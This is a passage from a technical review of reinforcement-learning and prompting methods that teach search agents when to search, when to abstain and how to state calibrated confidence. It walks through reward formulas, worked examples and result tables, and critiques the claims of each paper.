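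On Natural Questions, MASH with OTC-Strict and DPO performed similarly. MASH abstained on 85.4% of the questions that the base model never got right in ten tries and on 19.3% of those it always got right, compared with 84.5% and 12.9% for DPO. On HotpotQA, MASH was more cautious. Its answers were right 59.9% of the time, against 53.1% for DPO, but it also abstained on 31% of the questions the base model always got right, against 12% for DPO. Both did much better than prompting with examples, where only 31.5% of the HotpotQA answers were right.

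These abstentions differ from an ordinary "I don't know" because, under the search rule, the model's threshold for abstaining depends on the search engine it trained with. If searching would succeed only 30% of the time, the best policy is to answer from memory when the chance of being right is 35%, even though 65% of those answers will be wrong. The 2WikiMultiHopQA model, whose searches often failed, was right on 32.5% of the questions it chose to answer without searching (DPO did no better, at 31.6%). A developer who wants a model to answer only when it is 80% sure can't get one by removing the search tool from a MASH model.

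A perfect search engine causes a different problem. Gul and colleagues replaced theirs with a helper that returned the correct answer on request. Within 50 updates, every model was asking for help on every question, even though the best policy was still to answer from memory when possible. Asking is easy to discover and earns reward on every question, while relying on memory earns it only on some, and the model has to find out which. A similar collapse occurred with a direct reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, where the model abstained on every question within 25 updates. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) offers a theory of such abstention traps.

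### How a price can suppress needed searches

The simplest penalty subtracts the same amount from the reward for every search. Suppose four rollouts for one question are all correct, with 0, 1, 1 and 2 searches, and the penalty is 0.2 per search. The rewards are 1, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6, with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.14. GRPO makes the rollout without a search more likely and the one with two searches less likely. The two rollouts with one search have a reward equal to the mean, so GRPO doesn't reinforce or discourage them. The next table compares this penalty with the discounts in MASH.

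| Penalty | Rewards for 0, 1, 1, 2 searches | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Flat price of 0.2 | 1.00, 0.80, 0.80, 0.60 | +1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |
| OTC | 1.00, 0.90, 0.90, 0.77 | +1.30, +0.11, +0.11, −1.51 |
| Exponential, λ = 0.5 | 1.00, 0.50, 0.50, 0.25 | +1.61, −0.23, −0.23, −1.15 |
| OTC-Strict | 1.00, 0, 0, 0 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |

Under GRPO, the size of a fixed penalty for each search makes no difference when every rollout is correct, but it matters when some are wrong and can then harm training.

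Suppose a question needs two searches, and the model is right 50% of the time after searching twice and 15% of the time from memory. A correct answer earns a reward of 1. If each search carries a penalty of 0.2 whether or not the answer is correct, searching twice earns 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10 on average and guessing earns 0.15. Training then favours guessing, even though it is less accurate. Applying the penalty only to correct rollouts helps, because searching twice then earns 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.30. But a model early in training may search so badly that it is right only 20% of the time after two searches. Searching then earns 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12, which is less than guessing earns, so the model gives up searching before it has learned how.

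*SAAS* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of failure. With a fixed penalty on search calls, the model searched much less, its accuracy stayed below that of a model trained on answers alone, and training collapsed after about 250 updates. The flat penalty in the AdaSearch comparison caused similar but milder damage.

The relative discount in MASH does not penalize two searches on a question that needs them, unless another rollout in the group guesses the answer. If 8 of the 16 rollouts answer from memory, each with a 10% chance of being right, at least one succeeds in 57% of groups. Under OTC-Strict, every rollout that searched then scores 0, even if it found and read the right page. If exactly one guess is right, that rollout gets an advantage of +3.87 and each of the others gets −0.26. This may partly explain why OTC-Strict collapsed without a warm start, though Gul and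 colleagues did not test it.

The discount can also fail in the other direction. Once all 16 rollouts search exactly once, n is 1 and no rollout's reward is reduced. A model that has stopped trying to answer from memory then gets no signal to try again, which fits how the OTC models behave on Natural Questions.

### Telling wasted searches from useful ones

A better penalty would apply only to searches the model didn't need. Three methods from 2026 estimate which searches those are, each using a different comparison.

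SAAS sorts questions by whether the model needs search to answer them. During training, the model attempts each question in two groups of rollouts, one with the search engine and one without. If at least two rollouts without search are right, the question counts as "no search", and every search incurs a fixed penalty. If none is right without search and some are right with it, the question counts as "need search", and only searches beyond the fewest used in any correct rollout are penalized. Searches on all other questions carry no penalty. The penalty applies only to rollouts whose answer is fully right, and it starts only after a first stage of training on answers alone has stopped improving the model.

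With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, SAAS reached an average accuracy of 45.8% over seven datasets with 1.13 searches per question, compared with 41.2% and 1.47 searches for Search-R1. When Tang and colleagues penalized searches from the beginning of training, accuracy dropped to 40.9%, so the timing of the penalty matters about as much as its form. Sorting the questions only once, before training, gave 42.8%. The model's abilities change as it trains, and in one run the share of questions it could answer without searching rose from 12.7% after 100 updates to 24.3% after 300. Requiring one right answer instead of two gave an accuracy of 43.1%, as one would expect if single lucky guesses were counted as knowledge. The 7-billion-parameter SAAS model still searched on 45.9% of the questions it could answer from memory, compared with 82.8% for Search-R1.

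*Knowing When to Ask* (Kumar, Wu and Suley, 2026) proposes CARL, a method that does not penalize individual searches. As in PPO, a value function estimates the chance of a right final answer as the rollout goes on. CARL splits the rollout into segments for writing a query, extracting facts from the result and giving the answer. The advantage of a segment is the change in the estimate from its start to its end, except for the last segment, where it is the actual reward minus the estimate.

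Suppose the estimate starts at 0.10. A good search raises it to 0.60, a careless extraction drops it to 0.30, and the model then answers correctly anyway. The three segments get +0.50, −0.30 and +0.70, which add up to 0.90, the final reward of 1 minus the starting estimate. The careless extraction becomes less likely even though the rollout succeeded. When the model already knows the answer, the estimate starts near 1, so a search can't raise it much and may lower it by bringing in a misleading page.

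Kumar and colleagues tested this on questions that the 7-billion-parameter base model had answered correctly at least once in five tries without tools. CARL called a tool on 38.6% of them and Search-R1, trained with PPO, on 82.6%, which gives the reported 53% reduction in unnecessary calls. CARL was also more accurate on these questions (87.0% against 77.2%), and it still used tools on 97.8% of questions beyond the model's memory. Under this criterion, however, some sensible searches count as unnecessary. A model with only a 20% chance of recalling an answer has a 67% chance of getting it right at least once in five tries, but searching is still the sensible choice for such a question.

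CARL works only if its value function is fairly accurate. Kumar and colleagues trained it beforehand on 32,000 rollouts, which took about 420 GPU-hours for the larger model, roughly as much as the reinforcement learning itself. They also had the model store its own extract of the search results instead of the raw text, and they acknowledge that the comparison with Search-R1 does not isolate the effect of assigning credit by segment. Because CARL scores only the chance of being right and ignores time and money, it barely penalizes a search that is useless but harmless.

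In *CoBRA*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2026) measure the benefit of the tool directly. They build two versions of Qwen3-4B, one that never searches and one that always does, and run both on the same questions. Each version's score is its correctness minus a penalty for tool use, and the margin is the difference between the two scores. A new copy of the model first learns to imitate the better version on questions with a clear margin. Reinforcement learning then concentrates on the questions where the margin is unclear. The trainer forces some rollouts to search and others not to, so both options are always tested. It then compares the average scores of the two sets, adds a bonus to the advantage of every rollout in the better set, and subtracts the same amount from the others.

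CoBRA searched on 16.4% of the questions that favoured memory and failed to search on 1.2% of those that favoured the tool, compared with 24.9% and 24.4% after imitation alone. Although these decisions improved, accuracy on the questions that favoured memory fell from 67.7% after imitation to 58.2% at the end of training, a loss that a count of avoided searches would not show. Even if every needless search led to a wrong answer, the model must have answered at least a quarter of these questions wrongly from memory. Zou and colleagues report that overall accuracy rose from 48.2% after imitation to 57.3%, so the trade was worth making on their test sets.

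### Paying for extra searches

Some developers have done the opposite and rewarded models for searching more. *ReZero*, by Dao and Le (2025), rewards trying another query after the first one fails. *Pangu DeepDiver* (2025), from Huawei, adds a bonus for correct rollouts that used search if no rollout answered the question correctly without it.

An unconditional bonus of +0.2 per search would reverse the worked example. The rollout with two searches would get an advantage of +1.41 and the direct answer −1.41, so the model would learn to search for facts it already knew. The condition in DeepDiver prevents this in much the same way as the "need search" category in SAAS, but with a bonus instead of an exemption. A reward for retrying is easier to exploit, because a model can submit a weak first query to get the reward for the second.

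Whether to reward or penalize searches depends on the mistake the model is making. Rewarding each search suits a model that gives up after one poor result, or that searches too seldom for ordinary rewards to reinforce the habit, as with the Llama model that needed R1-Searcher's first stage. It also suits open-web questions whose answers lie several pages deep, if missing an answer is much worse than making a few more queries. Penalizing each search suits a model that already searches competently and does so out of habit, especially where queries are slow, expensive or likely to leak private details. A developer may want to reward searches first and penalize them later, since the experiments with SAAS suggest that a model should learn to search well before it is penalized for searching.

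## Calibrate-Then-Act: telling the agent its chance of being right

MASH and related methods change how a model searches by changing its reward, whereas Calibrate-Then-Act changes the information in the prompt. Ding and colleagues estimate the relevant probabilities separately, write them into the prompt, and let the model choose its next action. They test this on Qwen3-8B without further training and, in one task, also after GRPO with the estimates in every prompt. The reward for a right answer is 1, discounted for each check the model makes. If calibrated beliefs matter, they should change when the agent checks and when it commits to an answer, even with no new reward.

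### Pandora's Box

In the simplest test, one of several boxes holds a prize worth 1, and each box has a known probability of holding it. At each step, the agent can open a box, which multiplies its eventual reward by γ, or commit to a box and end the game. The task adapts a problem that Martin Weitzman posed in 1979, in which the agent must open a box before taking it. *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (2019) describes Weitzman's solution, which is to give each box an index and open the boxes in decreasing order of index. In the version for language models, the agent may commit to a box it hasn't opened.

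With two boxes, a single check always locates the prize, because if the checked box is empty, the prize is in the other one. Checking is therefore worth γ. Committing to the more likely box is worth its probability q, so the agent should commit when q is at least γ.

Ding and colleagues state this threshold as a general rule, but their own proof shows that it holds only in part when there are more boxes. Let V(S) be the expected reward from the best play when the set of boxes S remains, and let i* be the likeliest of them. Then

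$$V(S) = \max\{\,q,\ \gamma\,(q + (1-q)\,V(S \setminus i^*))\,\},$$

where V is 1 once a single box is left. Since V can't exceed 1, checking is worth at most γ. A probability above γ is thus enough reason to commit, but committing can also be right below γ.

Suppose there are four equally likely boxes and γ is 0.3. Committing at once earns 0.25 on average. Checking a box finds the prize a quarter of the time and otherwise leaves three boxes, where the best move is to guess, with a one-in-three chance of being right. Checking first therefore earns 0.3 × (0.25 + 0.75 × 1/3) = 0.15 on average, so the agent should commit even though 0.25 is below γ. The mistake doesn't affect the experiment, which compared the agents with the full calculation.

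In 100 games with three boxes, the model followed the best policy 94% of the time when it had the probabilities and could reason before acting. Its average reward was 0.625, close to the 0.649 for perfect play. Without the probabilities, it followed the best policy in 23% of games and earned 0.476. An agent that doesn't know the probabilities would pick the most likely box first in only about a third of games, which makes this comparison less impressive.

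Comparing agents that both had the probabilities is more informative. With reasoning off, the model followed the best policy in only 20% of games and earned 0.436. In one game, the boxes had probabilities of 0.04, 0.68 and 0.28, and γ was 0.2. Without reasoning, the model checked the 4% box, then the 68% box, and then took the last one, when the prize was worth only 0.04. With reasoning, it calculated that checking the 68% box was worth 0.192 and committing to it was worth 0.68, so it chose that box without checking.

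### Searching for little-known facts

The agent has no such ready-made probabilities when it answers questions. In the PopQA test, it can answer each of 1,000 questions from memory or retrieve a document first, with γ drawn between 0.1 and 0.65. Every agent's prompt includes γ and the average chance of being right after retrieval. Calibrate-Then-Act adds only the chance of being right from memory, p_da in the search rule, to the prompt.

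To estimate the model's chance of being right, Ding and colleagues start from its stated confidence, which had an expected calibration error of 0.618 before correction. The model could answer only 22.6% of the questions from memory, so if it was overconfident throughout, its stated confidence averaged about 84%. An agent that acted on such figures would never search, because even at the highest γ a search was worth only about 0.65 × 0.578 = 0.38.

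The correction that reduced this error to 0.029 uses isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls as stated confidence rises.

| Agent on PopQA | Questions with a search | Accuracy | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never searches | 0% | 22.6% | 0.226 |
| Always searches | 100% | 57.8% | 0.213 |
| Prompted, no reasoning | 97.7% | 61.9% | 0.244 |
| Prompted | 61.4% | 50.1% | 0.283 |
| Prompted with calibrated estimate | 65.3% | 51.2% | 0.293 |

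The estimate mainly changed which questions led the agent to search. The informed agent searched slightly more than the uninformed one, and its decisions closely followed the search rule's threshold, while the uninformed agent's showed little pattern. But the reward rose by only 0.010, and the paper gives no significance test for this difference. Switching on reasoning had already raised the reward by 0.039 without a calibrated estimate.

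The confidence estimate may explain why the gain is so small. Isotonic regression corrects the model's confidence but never reverses how two questions rank by confidence. If the model was equally sure of a fact it knew and one it didn't, the correction gives both the same probability. An agent that knew only the average success rates could earn about 0.26 by searching whenever γ was above 0.39. The informed agent's 0.293 is only modestly better, which suggests that the corrected confidence separates known from unknown questions only roughly.

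A developer could also apply the threshold in ordinary code. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent called UALA that answers directly when its confidence is above a threshold chosen on a small calibration set, and otherwise uses tools. Ding and colleagues don't compare their agent with a coded threshold, so their PopQA test shows that a model can follow the rule, but not that this works better than applying the rule in code. They also didn't test any agent trained by reinforcement learning on PopQA questions, and their case against ordinary reinforcement learning is based on a different task.

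### Reading files in an unknown format

In this task, the agent has to answer a question about a table stored as text, such as which user has the highest score. To load the file correctly, it needs to know which character separates the columns, which quotation mark the file uses, and whether to skip the first row. The filename gives hints. For example, "eu" in the name makes semicolons more likely. The agent can run a check that reveals one of the three properties, or run code based on its best guess and look at the output.

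Each check multiplies the final reward by a discount between 0.5 and 1, and each code run multiplies it by that discount raised to the power ρ. One code run therefore lowers the reward as much as four checks when ρ is 4, and two code runs lower it as much as one check when ρ is 0.5. The prompt includes both discounts.

For the informed agents, a small separate model, trained on the 1,400 training tasks, predicts the format from the filename. It gets individual properties right 67% of the time. The ordinary reinforcement-learning agent trains with GRPO on the same tasks, with the same discounted reward, but has to learn the link between names and formats on its own. The table shows averages over four values of ρ (0.5, 1, 2 and 4) on 300 test tasks.

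| Agent | Checks | Code runs | Accuracy | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 2.67 | 1.42 | 95.8% | 0.229 |
| Prompted with estimates | 2.51 | 1.41 | 94.5% | 0.240 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2.13 | 1.39 | 99.7% | 0.259 |
| Reinforcement learning with estimates | 1.98 | 1.46 | 99.1% | 0.268 |

Giving the agent the estimates raised its reward by 0.011 without training and by 0.009 with it. Reinforcement learning alone raised the reward by 0.030, more than the estimates did, but the agent with both had the highest reward.

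### Does ordinary reinforcement learning fail to adapt?

Ding and colleagues argue that ordinary reinforcement learning does not teach the agent to adapt to cost and uncertainty. Their main evidence is that the trained agent ran a check before its first code run on every test task, even when a code run cost less than a check. The informed agents varied their first action with the cost.

Lack of exploration during training is a more likely cause of this result than a reward based only on final correctness. GRPO only compares rollouts for the same task, so once all eight rollouts in a group start with a check, the agent gets no signal that starting with code might be better. *CARE-PO* (2026) argues that rewarding only final correctness makes extra exploration through tool calls rational, but that can't explain this result, because every check lowered the reward here.

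Training reduced the average number of checks from 2.67 to 2.13, so the agent often left at least one property unchecked. It may have learned to skip checks when the filename made the answer obvious, but we can't tell from the averages.

The benefit of the estimates also depends on the penalty for running code. The next table shows how much more reward the informed, trained agent earned than three alternatives. Two of these are fixed strategies, one that always runs the checks first and one that runs code first using the predicted format. Differences marked "n.s." are not statistically significant.

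| ρ | Against ordinary reinforcement learning | Against checks first | Against code first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.022 | +0.085 | +0.015 (n.s.) |
| 1 | +0.012 | +0.051 | +0.006 (n.s.) |
| 2 | +0.003 (n.s.) | +0.017 | +0.015 (n.s.) |
| 4 | −0.001 (n.s.) | −0.002 (n.s.) | +0.029 |

The informed agent beat ordinary reinforcement learning only when the penalty for running code was small. When the penalty was large, checking first was a good policy anyway, and the estimates made no measurable difference. The informed agent did not significantly beat both fixed strategies at any value of ρ, but it did about as well as the better one at each value, so nobody has to choose a strategy in advance.

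The evidence therefore shows only that one 8-billion-parameter model did not learn to vary its opening move on one synthetic task, which is a narrower claim than the paper makes. The MASH model, trained with a reward that penalized searches, learned to search selectively on Natural Questions without probabilities in its prompt, though it first needed practice at searching different numbers of times.

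### When the estimates are wrong

Ding and colleagues also gave the trained agent worse format predictions. With uniform probabilities, which carry no information about the format, its reward fell from 0.269 with the normal predictor to 0.251, slightly below the 0.259 from ordinary reinforcement learning. With predictions that put 95% confidence in wrong options, it fell to 0.203, below even the untrained agent's 0.229. An agent that relies on supplied probabilities therefore needs an estimator that gives low confidence when it can't predict well.

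Good estimates don't guarantee good decisions either. In one example from the paper, the trained agent's estimates were 85% that the file used semicolons, 59% for the quotation mark and 61% for not skipping a row. Each check multiplied the reward by 0.77. The agent began by checking the separator and the quotation mark. Checking the separator was a mistake, since assuming semicolons would preserve at least 85% of the expected reward and the check preserved only 77%. The agent left the row setting, which was much less certain, for later.

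The reward in these tests treats all wrong answers alike, whereas a real agent might make an irreversible mistake when deleting a file or sending a payment. *Agents' Last Doubt* (Liu, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) includes irreversible errors and lets the agent hand a decision to a human. The researchers tried every permitted action at each decision point, recorded what followed, and trained a separate controller on the outcomes. The controller outperformed a decision rule adapted from Calibrate-Then-Act.

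### β-GRPO: rewarding confident searches

Another approach puts uncertainty into the reward, so that the model needs no estimate in its prompt after training. *Search Wisely* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called β-GRPO. It measures the model's search confidence as the lowest probability the model assigned to any token in a rollout's search queries. A rollout with searches earns a reward of 1 only if the answer is right and this confidence is above a threshold β, which the team set at 0.4. Correct rollouts without a search keep their full reward.

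Training from scratch with this reward prevented the model from learning to search well, so Wu and colleagues started from a 3-billion-parameter Search-R1 model. After 200 more updates, its average exact-match accuracy over seven datasets was 34.4%, compared with 30.9% after the same training with the ordinary reward.

The team also tested whether each search was necessary by having the model answer the same sub-question without searching. β-GRPO reduced unnecessary searches only slightly, from 21.1% to 19.9% of all searches. It had a larger effect on under-searching, which the team counts as wrong conclusions in steps without a search. These fell from 42.0% to 34.7%.

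The confidence measure shows how predictable the wording of a query is, which may have little to do with whether the model needs the information. In the paper's example, the model is asked which country a football club is in and copies the question word for word as its query, with a confidence of 0.99. Copying is equally predictable whether or not the model knows the answer. The reward also doesn't train the model to be calibrated, because a wrong answer earns 0 whether the model's confidence in the search was high or low.

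### Scoring a search by the reliability it adds

Sun, Wu and Mao (2026), in *Search When Needed, Proceed When Reliable*, instead measure how much a search improves the model's next conclusion. Before training, they have the model write 32 short conclusions at each of 50,000 points in its rollouts, and another language model marks them right or wrong. They then fit a curve that estimates how often conclusions are right from the model's average uncertainty about their words. During training, they use this curve to give each step a reliability R between 0 and 1.

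A step without a search scores R − b, where b is the reliability at the average uncertainty in the calibration data. For a step with a search, the model writes new conclusions with and without the retrieved passages, and the score is the difference in reliability:

$$\Delta R = R_{with} - R_{without}.$$

The trainer averages these scores over the rollout, multiplies the result by 0.2, and adds it to the reward for a right answer and correct format.

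Suppose b is 0.50. If R is 0.90, continuing without a search scores +0.40, while a search that raises R to 0.92 scores +0.02. If R is 0.30, continuing without a search scores −0.20, while a search that raises R to 0.70 scores +0.40. The method doesn't penalize searches directly, but an agent that searches needlessly misses the score it would have earned by relying on sound knowledge.

This incentive differs from the search rule. If R is the same before either choice, the step score favours searching whenever R_with is above 2R − b. With b at 0.50, it never favours searching when R is above 0.75. When R is 0.30, it favours searching even if poor passages lower the reliability to 0.15, because searching then scores −0.15 and not searching scores −0.20. The reward for a right answer counteracts this, but the method has no γ with which the developer can set the penalty for a search.

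Sun and colleagues compared their method with others on seven datasets, using 7-billion-parameter models. They counted an answer as right if it contained the reference answer, which is more lenient than exact match. HiPRAG, the strongest alternative, treats a search as redundant if the model can reach the same conclusion without it.

| Method | Accuracy | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 60.4% | 1.53 |
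| β-GRPO | 62.4% | 1.83 |
| HiPRAG | 67.2% | 1.76 |
| Reliability scores | 69.3% | 1.64 |

Both methods that reward certainty were more accurate than Search-R1 but searched more. Compared with HiPRAG, the reliability scores reduced the average number of searches on single-fact questions from 1.51 to 1.19 and raised it on multi-hop questions from 2.09 to 2.23. The extra conclusions made each training step take 14.6% longer than with HiPRAG, but the finished model doesn't need to write them.

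A test on the 3-billion-parameter model compared raw and calibrated confidence. Accuracy was 61.2% without any reliability scores, 61.9% when the formulas used the model's raw confidence, and 65.9% when the same formulas used the calibrated curve. Raw confidence evidently did little on its own, but some of the gain from calibration may come from the size of the scores, which the curve also changes.

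The curve stays fixed while the model changes, so the model could raise its reliability scores by becoming surer of its wording without becoming more accurate. Sun and colleagues checked 10,000 searches by the trained model and found that conclusions with higher scores were still right more often. That supports using the scores to rank decisions, though a score of 0.80 may no longer mean that 80% of the conclusions with that score are right.

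## Calibration Agentic RL: rewarding accurate confidence

Sun and colleagues used confidence to score searches, but their model didn't have to report its confidence to the user. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) train a search agent to state its confidence alongside its answer, and reward it for doing so accurately. They call this Calibration Agentic RL. Before building it, they ran a pilot study of how tools affect a model's confidence.

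### The pilot study

The pilot compared three versions of Qwen2.5-3B: one without tools, one prompted to use a tool, and one trained by reinforcement learning to use it. The trained version was Search-R1 when the tool was search, and SimpleTIR, a comparable method for mathematics, when the tool was Python code. Neither kind of training rewarded calibration. The table shows the average confidence on questions that all three versions got wrong, so lower numbers are better. AIME is a difficult mathematics competition, and MATH-500 is an easier set of problems.

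| Test | No tool | Prompted to use tool | Trained to use tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (search) | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA (search) | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 (code) | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| AIME 2025 (code) | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
| MATH-500 (code) | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, while code made it less confident. A 72-billion-parameter model tested without training showed smaller changes in the same directions. Its confidence rose from 0.908 to 0.914 on Natural Questions and fell from 0.943 to 0.918 on AIME 2024.

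Xuan and colleagues attribute this to the feedback each tool gives. A faulty program often stops with an error message, a definite sign that something is wrong. A search engine returns pages whether or not they contain the answer, and the agent takes related text as support. This explanation is plausible, but the pilot doesn't test it. The team didn't vary how noisy the search results were or give any model both tools for the same questions.

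There are other explanations. Search training raised accuracy on Natural Questions from 15.5% to 43.1%, and a model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones should become more confident in all of them as its accuracy improves. The trained model's overconfidence, by the usual measure, probably shrank. If average confidence without tools was near 0.879, it exceeded accuracy by about 0.72, while the trained model's calibration error was 0.528.

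This can't explain the code results, where accuracy rose and confidence fell, but the prompts might. The prompt for the code-using versions includes two example confidences, 94 and 85, while the prompt for the version without tools includes only 94. In the AIME problem that the paper prints in full, both code-using versions give a confidence of exactly 85, so some of the drop could come from copying the example. The search prompts all use 94.

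The feedback explanation also predicts that a code agent's stated confidence should better separate its right answers from its wrong ones. AUROC tests this by measuring the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance level. The trained code agent scored 0.489 on AIME 2024 and 0.498 on AIME 2025. Its confidence had fallen overall but had not become any better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. In the printed problem, its program ran without an error and did the multiplication correctly, but it used the wrong numbers.

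Finally, some of the answers marked wrong in the search tests are open to dispute. One question asks when Bombay became Mumbai, and the reference answer is 1995. One retrieved passage gives November 1995 and another gives 6 March 1996. Search-R1 answered with the second date at 100% confidence. Its full confidence despite the conflicting dates supports the paper's account of overconfidence, but its answer had support in a retrieved passage.

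### Why the Brier score favours honesty

To reward accurate confidence, a trainer needs a score that a model can't improve by exaggerating. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated confidence q and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. If the answer's true chance of being right is p, the expected score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

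Only the first term on the right depends on q, and it is smallest when q equals p. Scores with this property are called proper. With a 70% chance of being right, stating 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.21, and stating 1 gives 0.30. The squaring is essential because, with the absolute difference between q and the outcome, the expected score would be lowest at q = 1 whenever p is above one half, and the best policy would be to claim certainty.

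The Brier score can also distinguish between models that have the same calibration error. The earlier model that knew 40 of 100 answers and stated 40% confidence every time had a calibration error of 0 but a Brier score of 0.24. If it had stated 100% for the 40 answers it knew and 0% for the other 60, both its calibration error and its Brier score would be 0. For this reason, *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports calibration error but never uses it to decide which method is better.

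AUROC has the opposite weakness, since it depends only on the order of the confidences. In *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026) fitted a correction to the confidences that an agent stated while working through Tau2-Bench, a test of conversational agents. The correction hardly changed AUROC but greatly improved a proper score. Even after the correction, the confidences were barely better than stating the agent's average success rate every time.

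### RLCR and the tie at zero

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, put the Brier score into a training reward, for models without tools. Their method, RLCR, uses

$$R = c - (q-c)^2,$$

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that honestly states q = p expects p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model earns most by giving the answer most likely to be right and then being honest about it.

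Damani and colleagues tested RLCR on HotpotQA questions that came with eight paragraphs, sometimes with the relevant ones removed. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with RLCR answered 62.1% of the questions correctly, compared with 63.0% when trained with a reward for correctness alone, but its calibration error was 0.03 instead of 0.37. Training for correctness alone reduced the calibration error on HotpotQA from the untrained model's 0.53, but raised it from 0.40 to 0.46 on six other test sets. RLCR lowered the error on those six sets to 0.21.

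Xuan and colleagues carried this reward over to search agents and found a weakness. A right answer at zero confidence earns 1 − 1 = 0, and a wrong answer at zero confidence also earns 0. Their margin-separated reward removes the tie:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + \beta_1\,(1-(1-q)^2) & \text{if right} \\ -\beta_2\,q^2 & \text{if wrong.} \end{cases}$$

The table compares the two rewards, with both β values at 0.5 as in the main experiments.

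| Answer and confidence | RLCR | Margin-separated |
|---|---|---|
| Right, 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Right, 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.375 |
| Right, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.125 |
| Wrong, 1 | −1 | −0.5 |

The tie matters because a model starts training overconfident. Suppose it has a 20% chance of being right but states 90% confidence. Under RLCR, such an attempt earns −0.45 on average, while a nonsense answer at zero confidence earns 0. The model can therefore learn to give up before it learns to state its confidence accurately. Once every rollout states zero confidence, all of them earn 0 whether they are right or wrong, which leaves GRPO no reward differences to learn from. Under the margin-separated reward, the same overconfident attempt earns about −0.03 on average, so giving up is hardly better than trying, and every right answer scores higher than every wrong one.

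Honesty remains the best policy only if the two β values are equal. The confidence that maximises the expected reward is

$$q = \frac{\beta_1 p}{\beta_1 p + \beta_2 (1-p)}.$$

Xuan and colleagues also tried β₁ = 0.25 and β₂ = 0.75. With these values, a model that has a 50% chance of being right maximizes its expected reward by stating 25% confidence.

### Accuracy and calibration after training

The team trained three models on Natural Questions and HotpotQA with GRPO and the Search-R1 search engine. The next table shows the 3-billion-parameter model's results on Natural Questions and on SimpleQA-verified, a set of 1,000 short factual questions that it had not trained on. The team used MASH, which penalises searches, as a comparison.

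| Reward | Natural Questions: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | SimpleQA-verified: accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 43.1% | 0.528 | 0.600 | 34.8% | 0.610 |
| MASH | 43.4% | 0.479 | 0.612 | 35.1% | 0.589 |
| RLCR | 22.3% | 0.091 | 0.941 | 21.2% | 0.027 |
| RLCR, Brier term × 1/3 | 44.5% | 0.307 | 0.677 | 35.8% | 0.203 |
| Margin-separated | 45.5% | 0.303 | 0.699 | 36.6% | 0.192 |

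RLCR has by far the best calibration here but only about half of Search-R1's accuracy on Natural Questions, which is consistent with a model that has learned to report low confidence when it is wrong. But a 7-billion-parameter model trained with RLCR was more accurate than Search-R1 on Natural Questions (65.2% versus 61.1%) and much less accurate on SimpleQA-verified (24.4% versus 40.7%).

Xuan and colleagues conclude that the margin-separated reward is better than RLCR with a weaker Brier term. But in the main experiments the two rewards are equivalent except for the penalty for bad format, which counts for relatively less under the margin-separated reward. Otherwise, the margin-separated reward is exactly 1.5 times the weakened RLCR reward, and GRPO cancels this factor when it divides by the standard deviation. The 7-billion-parameter model still scored 52.8% on HotpotQA with one and 56.8%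 with the other, so gaps of this size between runs may be chance. The evidence does support weakening the Brier term, because both versions avoided the collapse.

Both also left the model badly overconfident, with a calibration error of about 0.30 on Natural Questions. With the margin-separated reward, the other two models ended at 0.238 and 0.272. A correction after training might have done better. The paper tested one, but with a strength set in advance rather than fitted to data, and it lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's error only from 0.528 to 0.500. The fitted curve in Calibrate-Then-Act removed nearly all of the error, though on a different model and test. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) recommends comparing calibration training with an external correction that uses the same data and amount of computation, to check whether training achieves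 more than a simple correction could. The rise in AUROC is stronger evidence that training helped, since rescaling the confidences would leave their order unchanged.

### Transfer to live web search

Xuan and colleagues then replaced the Wikipedia copy with a commercial web-search service and tested the models on SimpleQA-verified. They also included a 14-billion-parameter model that they had trained for only 100 updates. Each cell gives the result for Search-R1, then for the margin-separated reward.

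| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 76.2%, 76.2% | 0.213, 0.175 | 0.659, 0.823 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.3%, 71.0% | 0.204, 0.176 | 0.831, 0.790 |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.3%, 85.0% | 0.140, 0.034 | 0.825, 0.765 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82.0%, 83.6% | 0.107, 0.070 | 0.732, 0.803 |

Calibration error was lower for all four models, so the training carried over. The ability to tell right answers from wrong ones improved in two models and declined in the other two. Training the 4-billion-parameter model would have done little to help a user decide which answers to check, even though its calibration error was very low.

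The better search engine improved calibration more than the reward did. With ordinary Search-R1 training, the 3-billion-parameter model's calibration error fell from 0.610 on the Wikipedia copy to 0.213 on the live web, because it was right more than twice as often. Its confidence seems to have stayed at about 96 or 97%, so it did not depend on the quality of the search results.

On much harder questions, the trained models went to the other extreme. On WebWalkerQA, the 3-billion-parameter model answered 3.0% of questions correctly, with a calibration error of 0.033 and an AUROC of 0.498. A model that stated 0% confidence on every question would have scored about the same. Stating 0% every time would give users fair warning, but it requires no judgement about individual answers.

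### Better reporting or better seeking?

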